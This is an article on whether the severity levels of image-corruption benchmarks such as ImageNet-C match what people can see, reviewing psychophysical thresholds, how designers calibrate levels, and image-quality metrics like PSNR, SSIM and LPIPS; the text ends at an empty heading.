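# Do severity levels in image-corruption benchmarks match what people notice? Human calibration and its limits

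## Corrupted images, severity levels, and what it means to notice

An image-corruption benchmark measures how well a computer-vision model copes with damaged pictures. Its designers take clean, labelled photographs, degrade each one with noise, blur, fog or compression, and count how often the model still names the contents correctly. A change counts as a corruption if the person applying it does so without any knowledge of the model. Most corruptions come in five strengths, called severity levels and numbered from 1 to 5. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption at five levels to images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

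A corruption function is a short piece of code that takes an image and a strength parameter and returns the altered image. The severity level picks one value from a list of strengths. In the software library yamle's adaptation of the ImageNet-C code, pixel values run from 0 for black to a maximum of 1. The noise function adds a random number to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 0.08 at level 1 and 0.38 at level 5. The contrast function shrinks each pixel's distance from the image's average colour to 40% of its original size at level 1 and 5% at level 5. Level 3 noise and level 3 contrast therefore have no unit in common.

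The output is a table for each model, listing its accuracy on the clean images and on every corruption at every level. The clean score matters because models make mistakes even on clean images. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, mislabelled 23.9% of the clean ImageNet photographs in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests.

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy over a range of image changes chosen without regard to the classifier. It differs from adversarial robustness, which is the worst-case accuracy when an attacker tailors a small change to that classifier to do the most harm.

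### What "mild" can mean

Suppose a person watches an image as a corruption slowly increases in strength from zero. At first, they cannot tell the damaged image from the clean one. The detection threshold, also called the just noticeable difference (JND), is the strength at which they reliably can. With more damage, they start to name objects wrongly. The recognition threshold is the strength at which their accuracy falls to a stated level. Eventually the image contains no useful information, and the person guesses.

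Someone who cannot tell two images apart has no basis for naming them differently. So for people, almost as a matter of logic, a corruption cannot cause recognition errors until it is detectable under the same viewing conditions. The gap between the two thresholds has to be measured, and it can differ from one corruption to the next.

For a model, as corruption worsens, the answer on some image changes first, then accuracy over many images drops, and then accuracy reaches chance. An answer can change without any drop in accuracy, as in a small worked example from *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022), which uses three photographs and six brightened copies. ResNet-50 labelled a third of the originals and a third of the copies correctly, so its accuracy was unchanged. But it gave one of the six copies a different label from its original, so its prediction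 consistency, the share of answers that stay the same, was 83%. Answers can be unstable even under very slight changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich showed ResNet-18, a small classifier, sequences of frames in which the image gradually changed scale, and its top answer switched between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

A stronger corruption does not necessarily harm a model more. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, includes a corruption that imitates frosted glass. At low severity, it lowered models' scores on one question set by 8.1 points on average, more than most corruptions did at high severity. It sometimes lowered scores more at low severity than at higher severities. As severity rises, a model's accuracy may therefore fall below a given level, recover and fall again, in which case the model has no single threshold.

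A designer who calls level 1 "mild" could mean that people cannot see the corruption, that they see it but still recognise everything, or that models lose little accuracy because of it, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Research on image compression for machines uses the term JND differently. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Token Compression in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that machine versions of the concept mostly define noticeability by recognition outputs or task performance. Despite the name, these versions are counterparts of the human recognition threshold. The difference is large in practice. *Perceptual Video Coding for Machines via Satisfied Machine Ratio Modeling* (2022) cites an experiment in which classifiers tolerated "JND images" with distortion that people would easily notice. The typical pixel error, worked out from the reported signal-to-noise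 ratio, was about a third of the full black-to-white range.

### How to measure a threshold

Asking people whether they see a difference gives poor measurements, since a cautious viewer and a confident one with equally good eyes will answer differently. Psychologists avoid this problem with a forced choice, in which the viewer sees a clean image and a corrupted one and must say which is which, even when unsure. A viewer who sees no difference will still be right half the time by guessing.

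Plotting the share of correct answers against the strength of the stimulus gives the psychometric function. In the two-option task, as May and Solomon (2013), in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, explain, the curve starts at 0.5 when the stimuli are identical and climbs towards 1 as the difference grows. A common general form is

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

where x is the strength, F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, γ is the guess rate and λ is the lapse rate. The lapse rate covers mistakes that have nothing to do with the stimulus, such as a wrong button or a wandering mind. It looks like a technicality, but May and Solomon warn that a single lapse on an easy trial can badly distort the fitted slope if the formula leaves λ out.

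The guess rate is the chance level, and it depends on the number of options:

| Options | Chance level | Halfway between chance and perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 53.1% |

Researchers often set the threshold halfway between chance and a perfect score. *Spatiotemporal integration of visual stimuli*, a study related to retinal implants, used 75% when viewers had two options and 62.5% when they had to pick one of four written characters. Other choices are legitimate, so a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing both the number of options and the target score. A score of 60% is weak with two options but respectable with sixteen. The number of options also matters when comparing people with models. An ImageNet classifier picks from a thousand labels, so chance is 0.1%, and a fair comparison requires giving people and the model the same list.

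For recognition, x now measures image damage, so the curve uses 1 − F(x) instead of F(x). Accuracy starts near perfect on clean images and falls to the guess rate as damage increases.

### Seeing the damage and naming the object

Detecting a corruption and recognising an object have different thresholds because they are different tasks. To detect a corruption, a viewer compares two versions of one scene, and any trace of damage is enough, even a few specks in an empty sky. To recognise an object, the viewer has to match a single image to a category in memory, which specks in the sky don't make harder.

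Pelli, Majaj and colleagues (2009), in *Grouping in object recognition*, distinguish detecting from identifying by the number of response categories, which is two for detecting and more than two for identifying. They consider identification with only two candidates a special case, because the viewer can look for whatever distinguishes the pair and ignore the rest. After many repetitions, the task hardly involves recognising objects. Their experiments used ten letters for this reason. This concern is relevant to tests that offer only "car" or "not a car", though photographs that change on every trial leave more to recognise than two fixed patterns would.

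Letters also show that visible damage and harmful damage can be only loosely related. *Letter Distortion Mapping in Amblyopia*, a paper on lazy eye, points out that a shaky or fuzzy A still reads as an A, while one faint extra line can turn an F into a P or an E. *The impact of amblyopia, reduced viewing conditions and binocular vision*, a review of reading research, describes an experiment in which blur had no significant effect on normally sighted readers until the strongest setting, 3 dioptres, when their top reading speed fell from 177.6 words a minute to 136.2.

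When people start making recognition errors but are not yet purely guessing, they can often still see that something is there. *Object Localization Does Not Imply Awareness of Object Category* cites experiments in which viewers categorised intact objects as well as they detected them, but categorised degraded objects less well than they detected them. "Detection" in that literature means noticing the object, whereas a detection threshold for a corruption concerns noticing the damage.

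### One car, made steadily brighter

The brightness function in yamle adds 0.1 to every pixel's brightness value at level 1, 0.2 at level 2, and so on up to 0.5 at level 5, and it caps values at 1. In a photograph of a car in a street, a mid-grey door with a value of 0.5 becomes a fifth brighter at level 1.

Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019), in *Learning to Observe*, measured how large a brightness change must be for people to notice it, using a forced-choice experiment with 120 people. Each trial showed two versions of a photograph side by side for five seconds, the original and a copy in which one object was brighter or darker, and the viewer had to pick the original. The average threshold for brightening, at 75% correct, was 0.228 of a photographic stop, or an increase of about 17% (a full stop is a doubling). For darkening, it was a decrease of about 16%. By this measure, the change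 to the grey door at level 1 is just above the detection threshold.

The comparison is rough because Dolhasz and colleagues altered a single object and showed viewers where to look, whereas a benchmark brightens the whole picture and leaves no unaltered surroundings for comparison. But Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, found a similar figure for whole images. They darkened photographs in 50 steps, and their twelve participants saw the image flicker at step 8.9 on average, or a darkening of about 15%.

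The change should be easier to see in darker parts of the car. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) gives a classical approximation, JND(X) = kX + ΔXₛ, in which the smallest visible change grows with the signal X, plus a constant ΔXₛ that matters when the signal is weak. Adding 0.1 to a black tyre with a value of 0.1 doubles it. The formula also implies that the threshold, as a percentage of the signal, should be somewhat lower for bright things than for dark ones, and Dolhasz and colleagues found lower thresholds for brighter objects.

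By level 5 the photograph looks badly overexposed. The grey door and everything lighter than it have reached the maximum, and much of the detail in those areas is gone. The tyre has risen only to 0.6, so the wheels and dark windows still stand out against the bodywork, and the object is still clearly a car.

Hu and colleagues tested this kind of recognition under time pressure. People saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not a car". For brightness, their accuracy showed no significant drop until the damage reached between 0.8 and 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale of visible change (the paper gives both figures). Hu and colleagues call the range below this limit "human-tolerated". ResNet-50 missed the car in three of eight example photographs, each altered in a different way and all easy for people.

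Chen and colleagues also tested detection in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by showing it two images and asking whether they differed. It first reported the darkening at step 20.3, a loss of roughly 35%, while people needed a loss of about 15%. With JPEG compression the order reversed, and GPT-4o reported a difference at step 41.3 of 100, while people needed step 52.7. The methods differed, since people watched for flicker and the model answered questions in words, and newer models may well do better. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a model's thresholds are always higher or always lower than a person's.

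The image of the car can be brightened well past the point where people notice the change before they begin to fail to recognize the car. A benchmark's five severity levels could fall anywhere between those two points, or outside them. For any corruption in a benchmark, we therefore need to find out whether people can see the damage at the mild levels while still naming the object, and whether the severe levels keep people, as well as models, from recognizing it.

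## How benchmark designers choose severity levels

Benchmark designers have to decide how much noise counts as level 1 and how much as level 5. They have mostly used three methods, none of which requires showing images to people: picking the parameters themselves, matching a new corruption to an older one on a measure of image similarity, or matching the number of mistakes a model makes.

### Parameters picked by hand

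ImageNet-C's 15 corruption types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital damage such as pixelation. Each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 versions of the test images. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also added variation within a level. For example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud. They store the results as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage.

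These are some of the values for full-size images in yamle's adaptation of the code:

| Parameter | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise: standard deviation | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Brightness: amount added | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| JPEG: quality setting | 25 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Fog: weight of the fog pattern | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

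Severity increases by different rules for different corruptions. Noise grows by roughly half at each level, while brightness rises by a fixed amount. By the classical approximation, equal steps in brightness become less noticeable as the image gets lighter. On the grey car door, the first step raises brightness by 20% and the last by 11%. Fog has the same weight at levels 3 and 4, which differ only in the texture of the cloud.

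A higher severity level can also change an image in a different way from the level below it. ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions for use during model development, one of which alters colour saturation. Levels 1 and 2 multiply saturation by 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves the picture almost grey. Level 3 doubles it, and levels 4 and 5 increase it much further. It is hard to say in what sense the vivid image at level 3 is more severe than the nearly grey one at level 2.

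The levels also depend on the size of the image. For 32-by-32-pixel images, such as those in CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the noise ranges only from 0.04 to 0.10. The most severe noise for small images is weaker than level 2 noise for large ones. This may be sensible, since a small image has less detail to lose, but it means "level 5 noise" has no fixed strength even within one family of benchmarks.

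Hendrycks and Dietterich do not explain how they chose the severity values. They say the corruptions range "from negligible to pulverizing" and illustrate this with five pictures of a frog under increasing impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels to extreme values. They do not report testing the levels on people, such as by checking whether viewers can see the corruption at level 1 or still name the object at level 5.

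Hendrycks and Dietterich write that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse humans, and that people easily cope with new Instagram filters. The second claim supports the benchmark's rule that researchers should not train a model on the corruptions used to test it, because people manage without such practice. Neither claim is about a particular severity level. They also cite experiments from 2017 in which people outperformed neural networks on noisy and blurred images, but those experiments predate ImageNet-C and cannot have tested its levels.

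Hand-picking therefore relies on the designers' own judgement, and other researchers may disagree. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer the internal representations of image models, uses ImageNet-C's corruptions but leaves out level 5, on the grounds that it often hides the object and makes classification impractical. This judgement, also based on example images, is plausible for heavy noise but much less so for brightness, since the brightened car stays recognisable at level 5. Dropping the top level for every corruption probably discards many images that people would recognise.

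### Dividing by AlexNet's errors

Since the levels are not equally hard across corruption types, a plain average of error rates would let the hardest types dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich deal with this in the scoring. For a model f and a corruption type c, let E(f, c, s) be the share of images the model gets wrong at level s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

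The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the corruption error (CE) over the 15 corruption types, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate has a large effect because that rate varies so much between corruptions. Averaged over the five severity levels, AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of brightened images and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 77 for both pixelation and JPEG compression. Multiplying by AlexNet's error rates of 71.8% and 60.7% shows that ResNet-50 mislabels about 55% of the pixelated images and about 47% of the compressed ones. The two scores are equal because AlexNet's error rate is also higher for pixelation, by about the same proportion.

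So the formula adjusts for how difficult each corruption is for AlexNet. If people found pixelated images easier than compressed ones, the score would not change. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline will do, even one that gets every image wrong, in which case CE is the model's average error. In principle, people could serve as the baseline, but if they made almost no mistakes on some corruption, the formula would divide by a number close to zero, and a model's small weakness there could dominate the score.

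The formula also gives all five levels equal weight. Ten extra errors per hundred images raise the score by the same amount at level 1 as at level 5, whether or not people can still recognise the objects at level 5.

A variant called relative mCE first subtracts each model's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones, to measure how much accuracy the model loses to corruption. On this measure ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from the lack of progress that supposedly superhuman classifiers are "decidedly subhuman". This may well be true, but they base it on a comparison between two models rather than between models and people.

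### Tying levels to a measured property

A designer can make hand-picked levels easier to check by stating what each level does to the image. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) does this for systems that look for missing people in drone photographs. For each corruption, Vinaykumar and Kamasani name a property, such as contrast or average brightness, and require its average over 20 test images to rise or fall steadily across three levels. Eight of their nine corruptions passed. They found no usable measure for rain streaks, so they set those levels by the number of streaks and checked them by eye.

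Physical units allow a rough comparison with human thresholds. The low-light corruption reduces the light by 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 photographic stops. Its mildest level, level 1, removes about two-thirds of the light, while viewers in Dolhasz and colleagues' experiment could detect a darkening of about 16%. People would almost certainly notice even level 1.

But two corruptions can match on a measurement and still differ in difficulty. At level 3, *AegisBench*'s smoke and dust leave images with almost the same contrast, 0.0475 and 0.0489. On one of the two datasets, the YOLOv11 detector found 39.1% of the people in the smoky images but only 5.8% in the dusty ones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani are right not to use contrast to equate difficulty.

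The same level can also have different effects in different photographs. *AegisBench* scales motion blur to the size of the frame, so at level 3 the blur is 100 pixels long in one dataset and 16 pixels long in the other. Most people in both datasets are between 32 and 96 pixels across. Level 3 therefore smears most people over more than their own width in one dataset and over only a fraction of it in the other, and a human viewer would be unlikely to judge the two equally severe.

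Designers can also use real-world measurements. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, bases its rain and snow on statistics of how real weather looks in images. This helps make the corruptions realistic, but realism is separate from visibility. Real drizzle may be hard to see in a photograph, and a blizzard may hide everything.

### Matching by a similarity metric

In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) wanted corruptions that depend on the layout of a scene. ImageNet-C blurs the whole picture evenly, whereas a moving camera blurs nearby objects more than distant ones, and real fog thickens with distance. The strengths of their new corruptions did not initially match ImageNet-C's five levels, so they added a calibration step.

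Kar and colleagues set severity levels using SSIM, a score of how well a corrupted image preserves the local structure of the clean one, with 1 for identical images. For example, they measure the average SSIM of ImageNet-C's motion blur at level 1, then adjust their own motion blur until its average over the same images is equal. They repeat this for the other four levels. For corruptions with no counterpart in ImageNet-C, they raise the strength step by step while keeping SSIM in a similar range. They leave out changes that alter the scene itself, such as a new camera angle or an object blocking the view.

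Matching SSIM to ImageNet-C makes the two benchmarks easier to compare, but it takes ImageNet-C's severity levels as given. If level 1 motion blur in ImageNet-C is already obvious to people, the matched version probably is too, and the calibration wouldn't reveal it. Treating matched levels as equally severe for people also assumes that images with equal SSIM look equally damaged. This is doubtful for the new corruptions because they can affect some parts of an image more than others. An evenly blurred street and a street with a badly blurred car in front of a sharp background could have the same average SSIM, but someone trying to name the car would find the second much harder.

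Kar and colleagues checked the realism of their images partly by eye and partly with a model. They refocused 200 images with both their own code and Adobe After Effects, a professional editing program, and the model's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.80. This supports using their code in place of After Effects to test models, but it doesn't measure what people notice.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that base each decision on a list of named concepts, so that a person can inspect the reasons. They took four corruptions directly from ImageNet-C and designed six to imitate sensor faults such as dead pixels and missing lines. Before testing any model on these, they used SSIM and PSNR to compare clean and corrupted versions of 500 images per dataset. PSNR is measured in decibels and falls as the pixel errors grow.

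They set two conditions for their own corruptions. The damage had to increase at every level, and the scores had to stay within a corridor based on ImageNet-C, from a PSNR of about 25 with high SSIM at level 1 to a PSNR of 12 to 14 and an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at level 5. Their measurements on ImageNet include the following:

| Corruption | PSNR, level 1 | PSNR, level 5 | SSIM, level 1 | SSIM, level 5 |
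|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 24.5 | 13.4 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Motion blur | 23.7 | 18.0 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| JPEG compression | 29.0 | 24.7 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Fog | 14.4 | 12.2 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Patch masking (their own) | 24.6 | 11.8 | 0.97 | 0.67 |

The first four rows show how uneven ImageNet-C's own levels are. By both metrics, fog at level 1 changes the image more than JPEG compression does at level 5. Fog also barely changes between levels 3 and 4, with PSNR going from 12.7 to 12.6 and SSIM from 0.53 to 0.52, as one might expect from the repeated value in the code. There is therefore no single set of values for a corridor "based on ImageNet-C" to follow. In PSNR, the corridor that Zhang and colleagues chose is close to the values for Gaussian noise, and neither fog nor JPEG compression would fit inside it.

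Satisfying both metrics at once is also hard. At level 5, all six new corruptions come close to the PSNR target, but only two have an SSIM between 0.30 and 0.40. Patch masking, which covers up to 30% of the picture, misses the range because it leaves the rest unchanged. At level 1 it covers 2% of the picture and has an SSIM of 0.97, higher than JPEG compression has at any level, though a viewer would probably spot the patch immediately.

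Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that severity levels are comparable only within a corruption type, and their results support this. At level 5, patch masking has a lower PSNR than Gaussian noise, yet their three models classified 47% to 54% of the masked images correctly and only 5% to 9% of the noisy ones.

### Matching by a model's mistakes

If corruptions with similar metric scores are not similarly difficult, a designer can target difficulty directly. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) did this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* when they built ImageNet-C-bar (written ImageNet-C̄). They suspected that some training methods do well on ImageNet-C because those methods expose the model to similar-looking corruptions, and they wanted unfamiliar corruptions to test this.

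The designers began with 30 new corruptions, each at ten strengths. For each corruption, they formed groups of five strengths across which a baseline model's errors were spread roughly as they are across ImageNet-C's levels. They then combined groups from ten different corruptions into a candidate benchmark, keeping it only if the baseline's average error was within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C. They sampled 100,000 such candidates and selected the ten corruption types that contributed most to the distance from ImageNet-C, as measured by the internal features of a trained network.

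Holding the error rate fixed was necessary because more heavily distorted images tend to be further from ImageNet-C, so a search for distance alone would mostly have picked the most destructive settings. The error rates matched closely on average, with the baseline, a ResNet-50, getting 58.1% of ImageNet-C's images wrong and 57.7% of the new ones. Its error on individual corruptions still differs widely, at 34.3% for Perlin noise, a smooth cloudy pattern, and 84.7% for concentric sine waves.

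The match also holds only for the baseline. Another ResNet-50, trained with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, had an error of 49.3% on ImageNet-C and 56.6% on the new corruptions. There is no reason to expect the two benchmarks to be equally hard for people, whose visual experience differs from the baseline's training far more than Patch Gaussian training does.

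Mintun and colleagues required images to stay "human interpretable" at all ten strengths, but they report no experiment to check this. The requirement also sets only an upper limit on severity, so it gives no information about whether people notice the mildest level.

Mu and Gilmer (2019) combined a model's errors with their own judgement more explicitly in *MNIST-C*, a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits. They chose one strength per corruption, strong enough to reduce models' accuracy but not to change which digit a person would see, which they checked by thorough visual inspection. A simple network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean digits to 91.2%, and Mu and Gilmer considered most of the mistakes easy for a person to avoid. Their judgement is better evidence about people than an error rate alone. Still, some of the images may be hard for people too, and a designer who knows the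 right answer and has no time limit tends to overestimate how legible an image is.

Choosing strengths by how much they hurt a model also builds that model's weaknesses into the scale. A corruption that confuses the model but hardly bothers people will reach the target error at a low strength, while another that bothers people just as little may need a much higher strength. Even the order of the levels can differ, since *VLM-RobustBench* found only weak to moderate correlations between visual severity and the accuracy that models lose.

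Using a similarity metric and a model's errors together would not show how severe a corruption is for people. *AegisBench*'s smoke and dust have nearly the same contrast, but YOLOv11 does far worse in dust. Perhaps the dust, which includes coarse grain, hides more of each person, in which case human searchers would struggle with it too. Or the grain may interfere with this particular detector but not with human searchers. Both explanations fit the contrast values and detection rates, so telling them apart requires showing the images to people.

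## Measuring visible change with image-quality metrics

Testing every corruption on people is slow, so researchers often estimate how damaged an image looks with a full-reference quality metric, such as PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, VIF or VSNR. These metrics compare a clean image with its corrupted copy and return a number for the difference. Researchers usually check them against people's ratings of damaged pictures. Drenkow and Unberath (2025) point out in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* that the raters judge only how good a picture looks, typically on a scale from 1 to 5, without having to judge its content. A metric can therefore agree well with the ratings and still predict poorly when people will notice damage or misname an object.

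### PSNR and SSIM

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends only on the size of the pixel errors. To compute it, subtract one image from the other, square the differences and average them, which gives the mean squared error (MSE). For pixel values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a closer match. The square root of the MSE is the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which is the typical size of a pixel error and equals 10^(−PSNR/20). An RMS error of 0.1, a tenth of the black-to-white range, gives a PSNR of 20 dB. Doubling the RMS error lowers PSNR by about 6 dB.

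PSNR contains no model of human vision. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) notes that PSNR often correlates poorly with perceived quality, especially when the damage is uneven across the picture. The pattern of the errors also affects how people see an image, but PSNR doesn't measure it. In the University of Cambridge's *Estimating quality degradation due to standard distortions*, an online comparison of metrics, noisy images look better than blurry ones with the same PSNR, and an added sine-wave pattern is the most noticeable damage.

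SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the images one small window at a time:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the clean and corrupted windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which measures how much their pixel values rise and fall together. The constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1, prevent division by numbers close to zero. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1. Some researchers report 1 − SSIM instead, so that a higher number means more damage.

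The same corruption can lower SSIM by very different amounts in different parts of a picture. Adding 0.1 to every pixel gives a score of 0.98 in an even grey area with a value of 0.5, but 0.80 in a dark area with a value of 0.1. ImageNet-C's level 1 noise, with a standard deviation of 0.08, gives about 0.77 in a textured area with a standard deviation of 0.1, but about 0.15 in a patch of smooth sky with a standard deviation of 0.01. This difference in noise scores roughly matches human vision, since grain is easier to see against a smooth background.

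SSIM's developers tested it in 2004 on photographs with compression damage, and it followed people's ratings more closely than PSNR did. Compression is only one of the corruptions in a robustness benchmark, so SSIM may not work as well for fog or a warped image.

### LPIPS

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images using the internal features of a neural network, usually one trained to classify photographs, instead of their pixels. Both images go through the same network. At several layers, the method rescales the two sets of features to a common length, subtracts one from the other, weights and squares the differences, and averages them over the picture. The score is the sum of these averages across layers, and it is 0 for identical images and higher for larger differences.

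LPIPS's developers fitted its weights to human judgements. They showed people a small patch of an image with two altered copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. According to *ML-CLIPSim* (2026), metrics like LPIPS correlate with human judgement significantly better than earlier ones. But people judged only which of two changes was larger, so their answers don't show whether either change would stop someone from recognising an object.

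A common version of LPIPS uses AlexNet, the classifier whose errors also form the denominator of ImageNet-C's summary score. This makes it an awkward substitute for human judgment when comparing people with classifiers. A network trained to recognize dogs in any light can benefit from ignoring a loss of contrast that a viewer would see immediately. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) suggests that a quality metric need not ignore the same changes as a classifier.

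### VIF, VSNR and visual change

VIF (Visual Information Fidelity) is an estimate of how much of the information that a viewer could extract from the clean image is still available in the corrupted one. The calculation splits each image into patterns of different sizes and orientations and treats the corruption as a mixture of lost contrast and added noise. In simplified form,

VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²S / (V + N)) / Σ log₂(1 + S / N)

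where S is the strength of the clean signal, g is the factor by which its contrast changes, V is the noise that the corruption adds, and N is the noise in the viewer's own visual system. The sums run over all the patterns in the image.

If S is 15 times N for a single pattern, the clean image provides log₂(16), or 4 bits. If the corruption adds noise four times as strong as the viewer's own, the signal is three times the total noise, which leaves 2 bits and a VIF of 0.5. If the corruption instead doubles the contrast and adds no noise, VIF rises to about 1.5, because the pattern stands out more than in the original.

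The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) uses results from vision experiments to estimate the detection threshold, the smallest difference between two images that a person could see. If the difference is below this threshold, VSNR is infinite. Otherwise it is a finite number of decibels that falls as the visible damage grows.

Hu and colleagues combine VIF and VSNR into their measure of visual change:

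Δv = 0, if VSNR is infinite or VIF is greater than 1
Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

They wanted a scale that does not depend on each corruption's parameters, since brightening may reveal an object in a dark photograph but hide one in a pale photograph. They chose VIF because earlier comparisons had found that its scores matched human opinion most closely, and VSNR because it was good at identifying invisible changes. VIF dates from 2006, so its early comparisons could not have included LPIPS, which appeared in 2018.

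Δv can be 0 even when a change is visible, as with the doubled contrast in the example above, which most people would notice. Hu and colleagues include such improvements among the changes scored 0 because they do not harm recognition. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it makes Δv unsuitable for measuring whether people notice a change. The scale can also jump at the detection threshold. If VIF is 0.9 when VSNR stops being infinite, Δv goes directly from 0 to 0.1.

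Hu and colleagues say people have no trouble recognising an out-of-focus car in one of their example photographs, even though its Δv is 0.985, close to the maximum. A brightened car has a Δv of 0.507. A Δv of 0.985 therefore does not mean that 98.5% of what a person needs to recognise the car is gone. Δv is also not designed for corruptions that move parts of the picture around, because VIF assumes that the damage is locally a mixture of lost contrast and added noise.

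### How strong ImageNet-C's levels are

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, used PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS to measure the severity levels of several benchmarks. Their own benchmark, COCO-Degradation, applies 19 ImageNet-C-style corruptions, among others, to photographs from COCO, a dataset for object detection. For each corruption and level, they averaged each metric over the images. These are some of the results:

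| Corruption | Metric | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | PSNR (dB) | 21.7 | 16.0 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 9.4 |
| Brightness | LPIPS | 0.042 | 0.095 | 0.153 | 0.209 | 0.263 |
| Gaussian noise | PSNR (dB) | 22.3 | 19.0 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Gaussian noise | LPIPS | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Fog | PSNR (dB) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
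| Fog | LPIPS | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.404 |
| Elastic transform | PSNR (dB) | 14.4 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| Elastic transform | LPIPS | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

PSNR is easier to interpret when converted from decibels to pixel error. Brightness at level 1 has a PSNR of 21.7 dB, or an RMS error of about 0.082. This error is a little less than the 0.1 that the code adds, partly because pixel values cannot go above 1. Gaussian noise at level 5 has a PSNR of 10.6 dB, or an RMS error of about 0.29, nearly a third of the black-to-white range.

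The steps between levels are uneven, but how uneven depends on the metric. For brightness, PSNR falls by 5.7 dB between levels 1 and 2 and by 1.4 dB between levels 4 and 5. Much of this difference comes from the logarithm in PSNR. RMS error, which has no logarithm, rises by 0.076 and 0.050 over the same two steps. Measured by LPIPS, the brightness levels are almost evenly spaced. A designer who wants equal steps therefore has to choose a metric, and only people's judgements can show which metric matches what they see.

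In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, the PSNR of fog images hardly changes between levels 3 and 4. Wickrema, Leary and colleagues (2025) found a similar plateau in *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* when they scored 750,000 ImageNet-C images with DreamSim, a newer metric based on higher-level features. They also remark that the fog levels look much alike.

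The severity levels for elastic transform, which warps the image, are out of order. By both PSNR and LPIPS, level 2 is the most severe and level 5 is milder than level 1. Becker and colleagues explain that a lower level can shift the whole picture further than a higher one. Such a shift moves nearly every pixel, which lowers PSNR even if each object keeps its shape.

Wickrema and colleagues showed this sensitivity by cropping 1 to 10 pixels from each edge of about 2,000 photographs, a change they describe as almost imperceptible. PSNR and SSIM dropped sharply after a crop of just a few pixels, while DreamSim changed the least of the four metrics tested. The study included no viewing experiment, so "almost imperceptible" is the researchers' own judgement, but few people would notice a missing 2-pixel border. A low PSNR or SSIM is therefore weak evidence of visible damage when the corruption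 shifts the image.

Severity numbers are even less comparable between benchmarks. Becker and colleagues also measured a set of distortions from image-quality research, in which Gaussian blur at level 3 has a PSNR of 27.4 dB and an LPIPS of 0.161. The ImageNet-C-style blur has almost the same scores at level 1, 27.5 dB and 0.171.

Which of two corruptions ranks as worse can even depend on the metric. In Becker and colleagues' results, fog at level 1 is worse than noise at level 1 by SSIM (1 − SSIM of 0.163 against 0.010) but milder by LPIPS (0.206 against 0.329). The SSIM figures, however, are hard to reconcile with other measurements.

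### A warning about the SSIM figures

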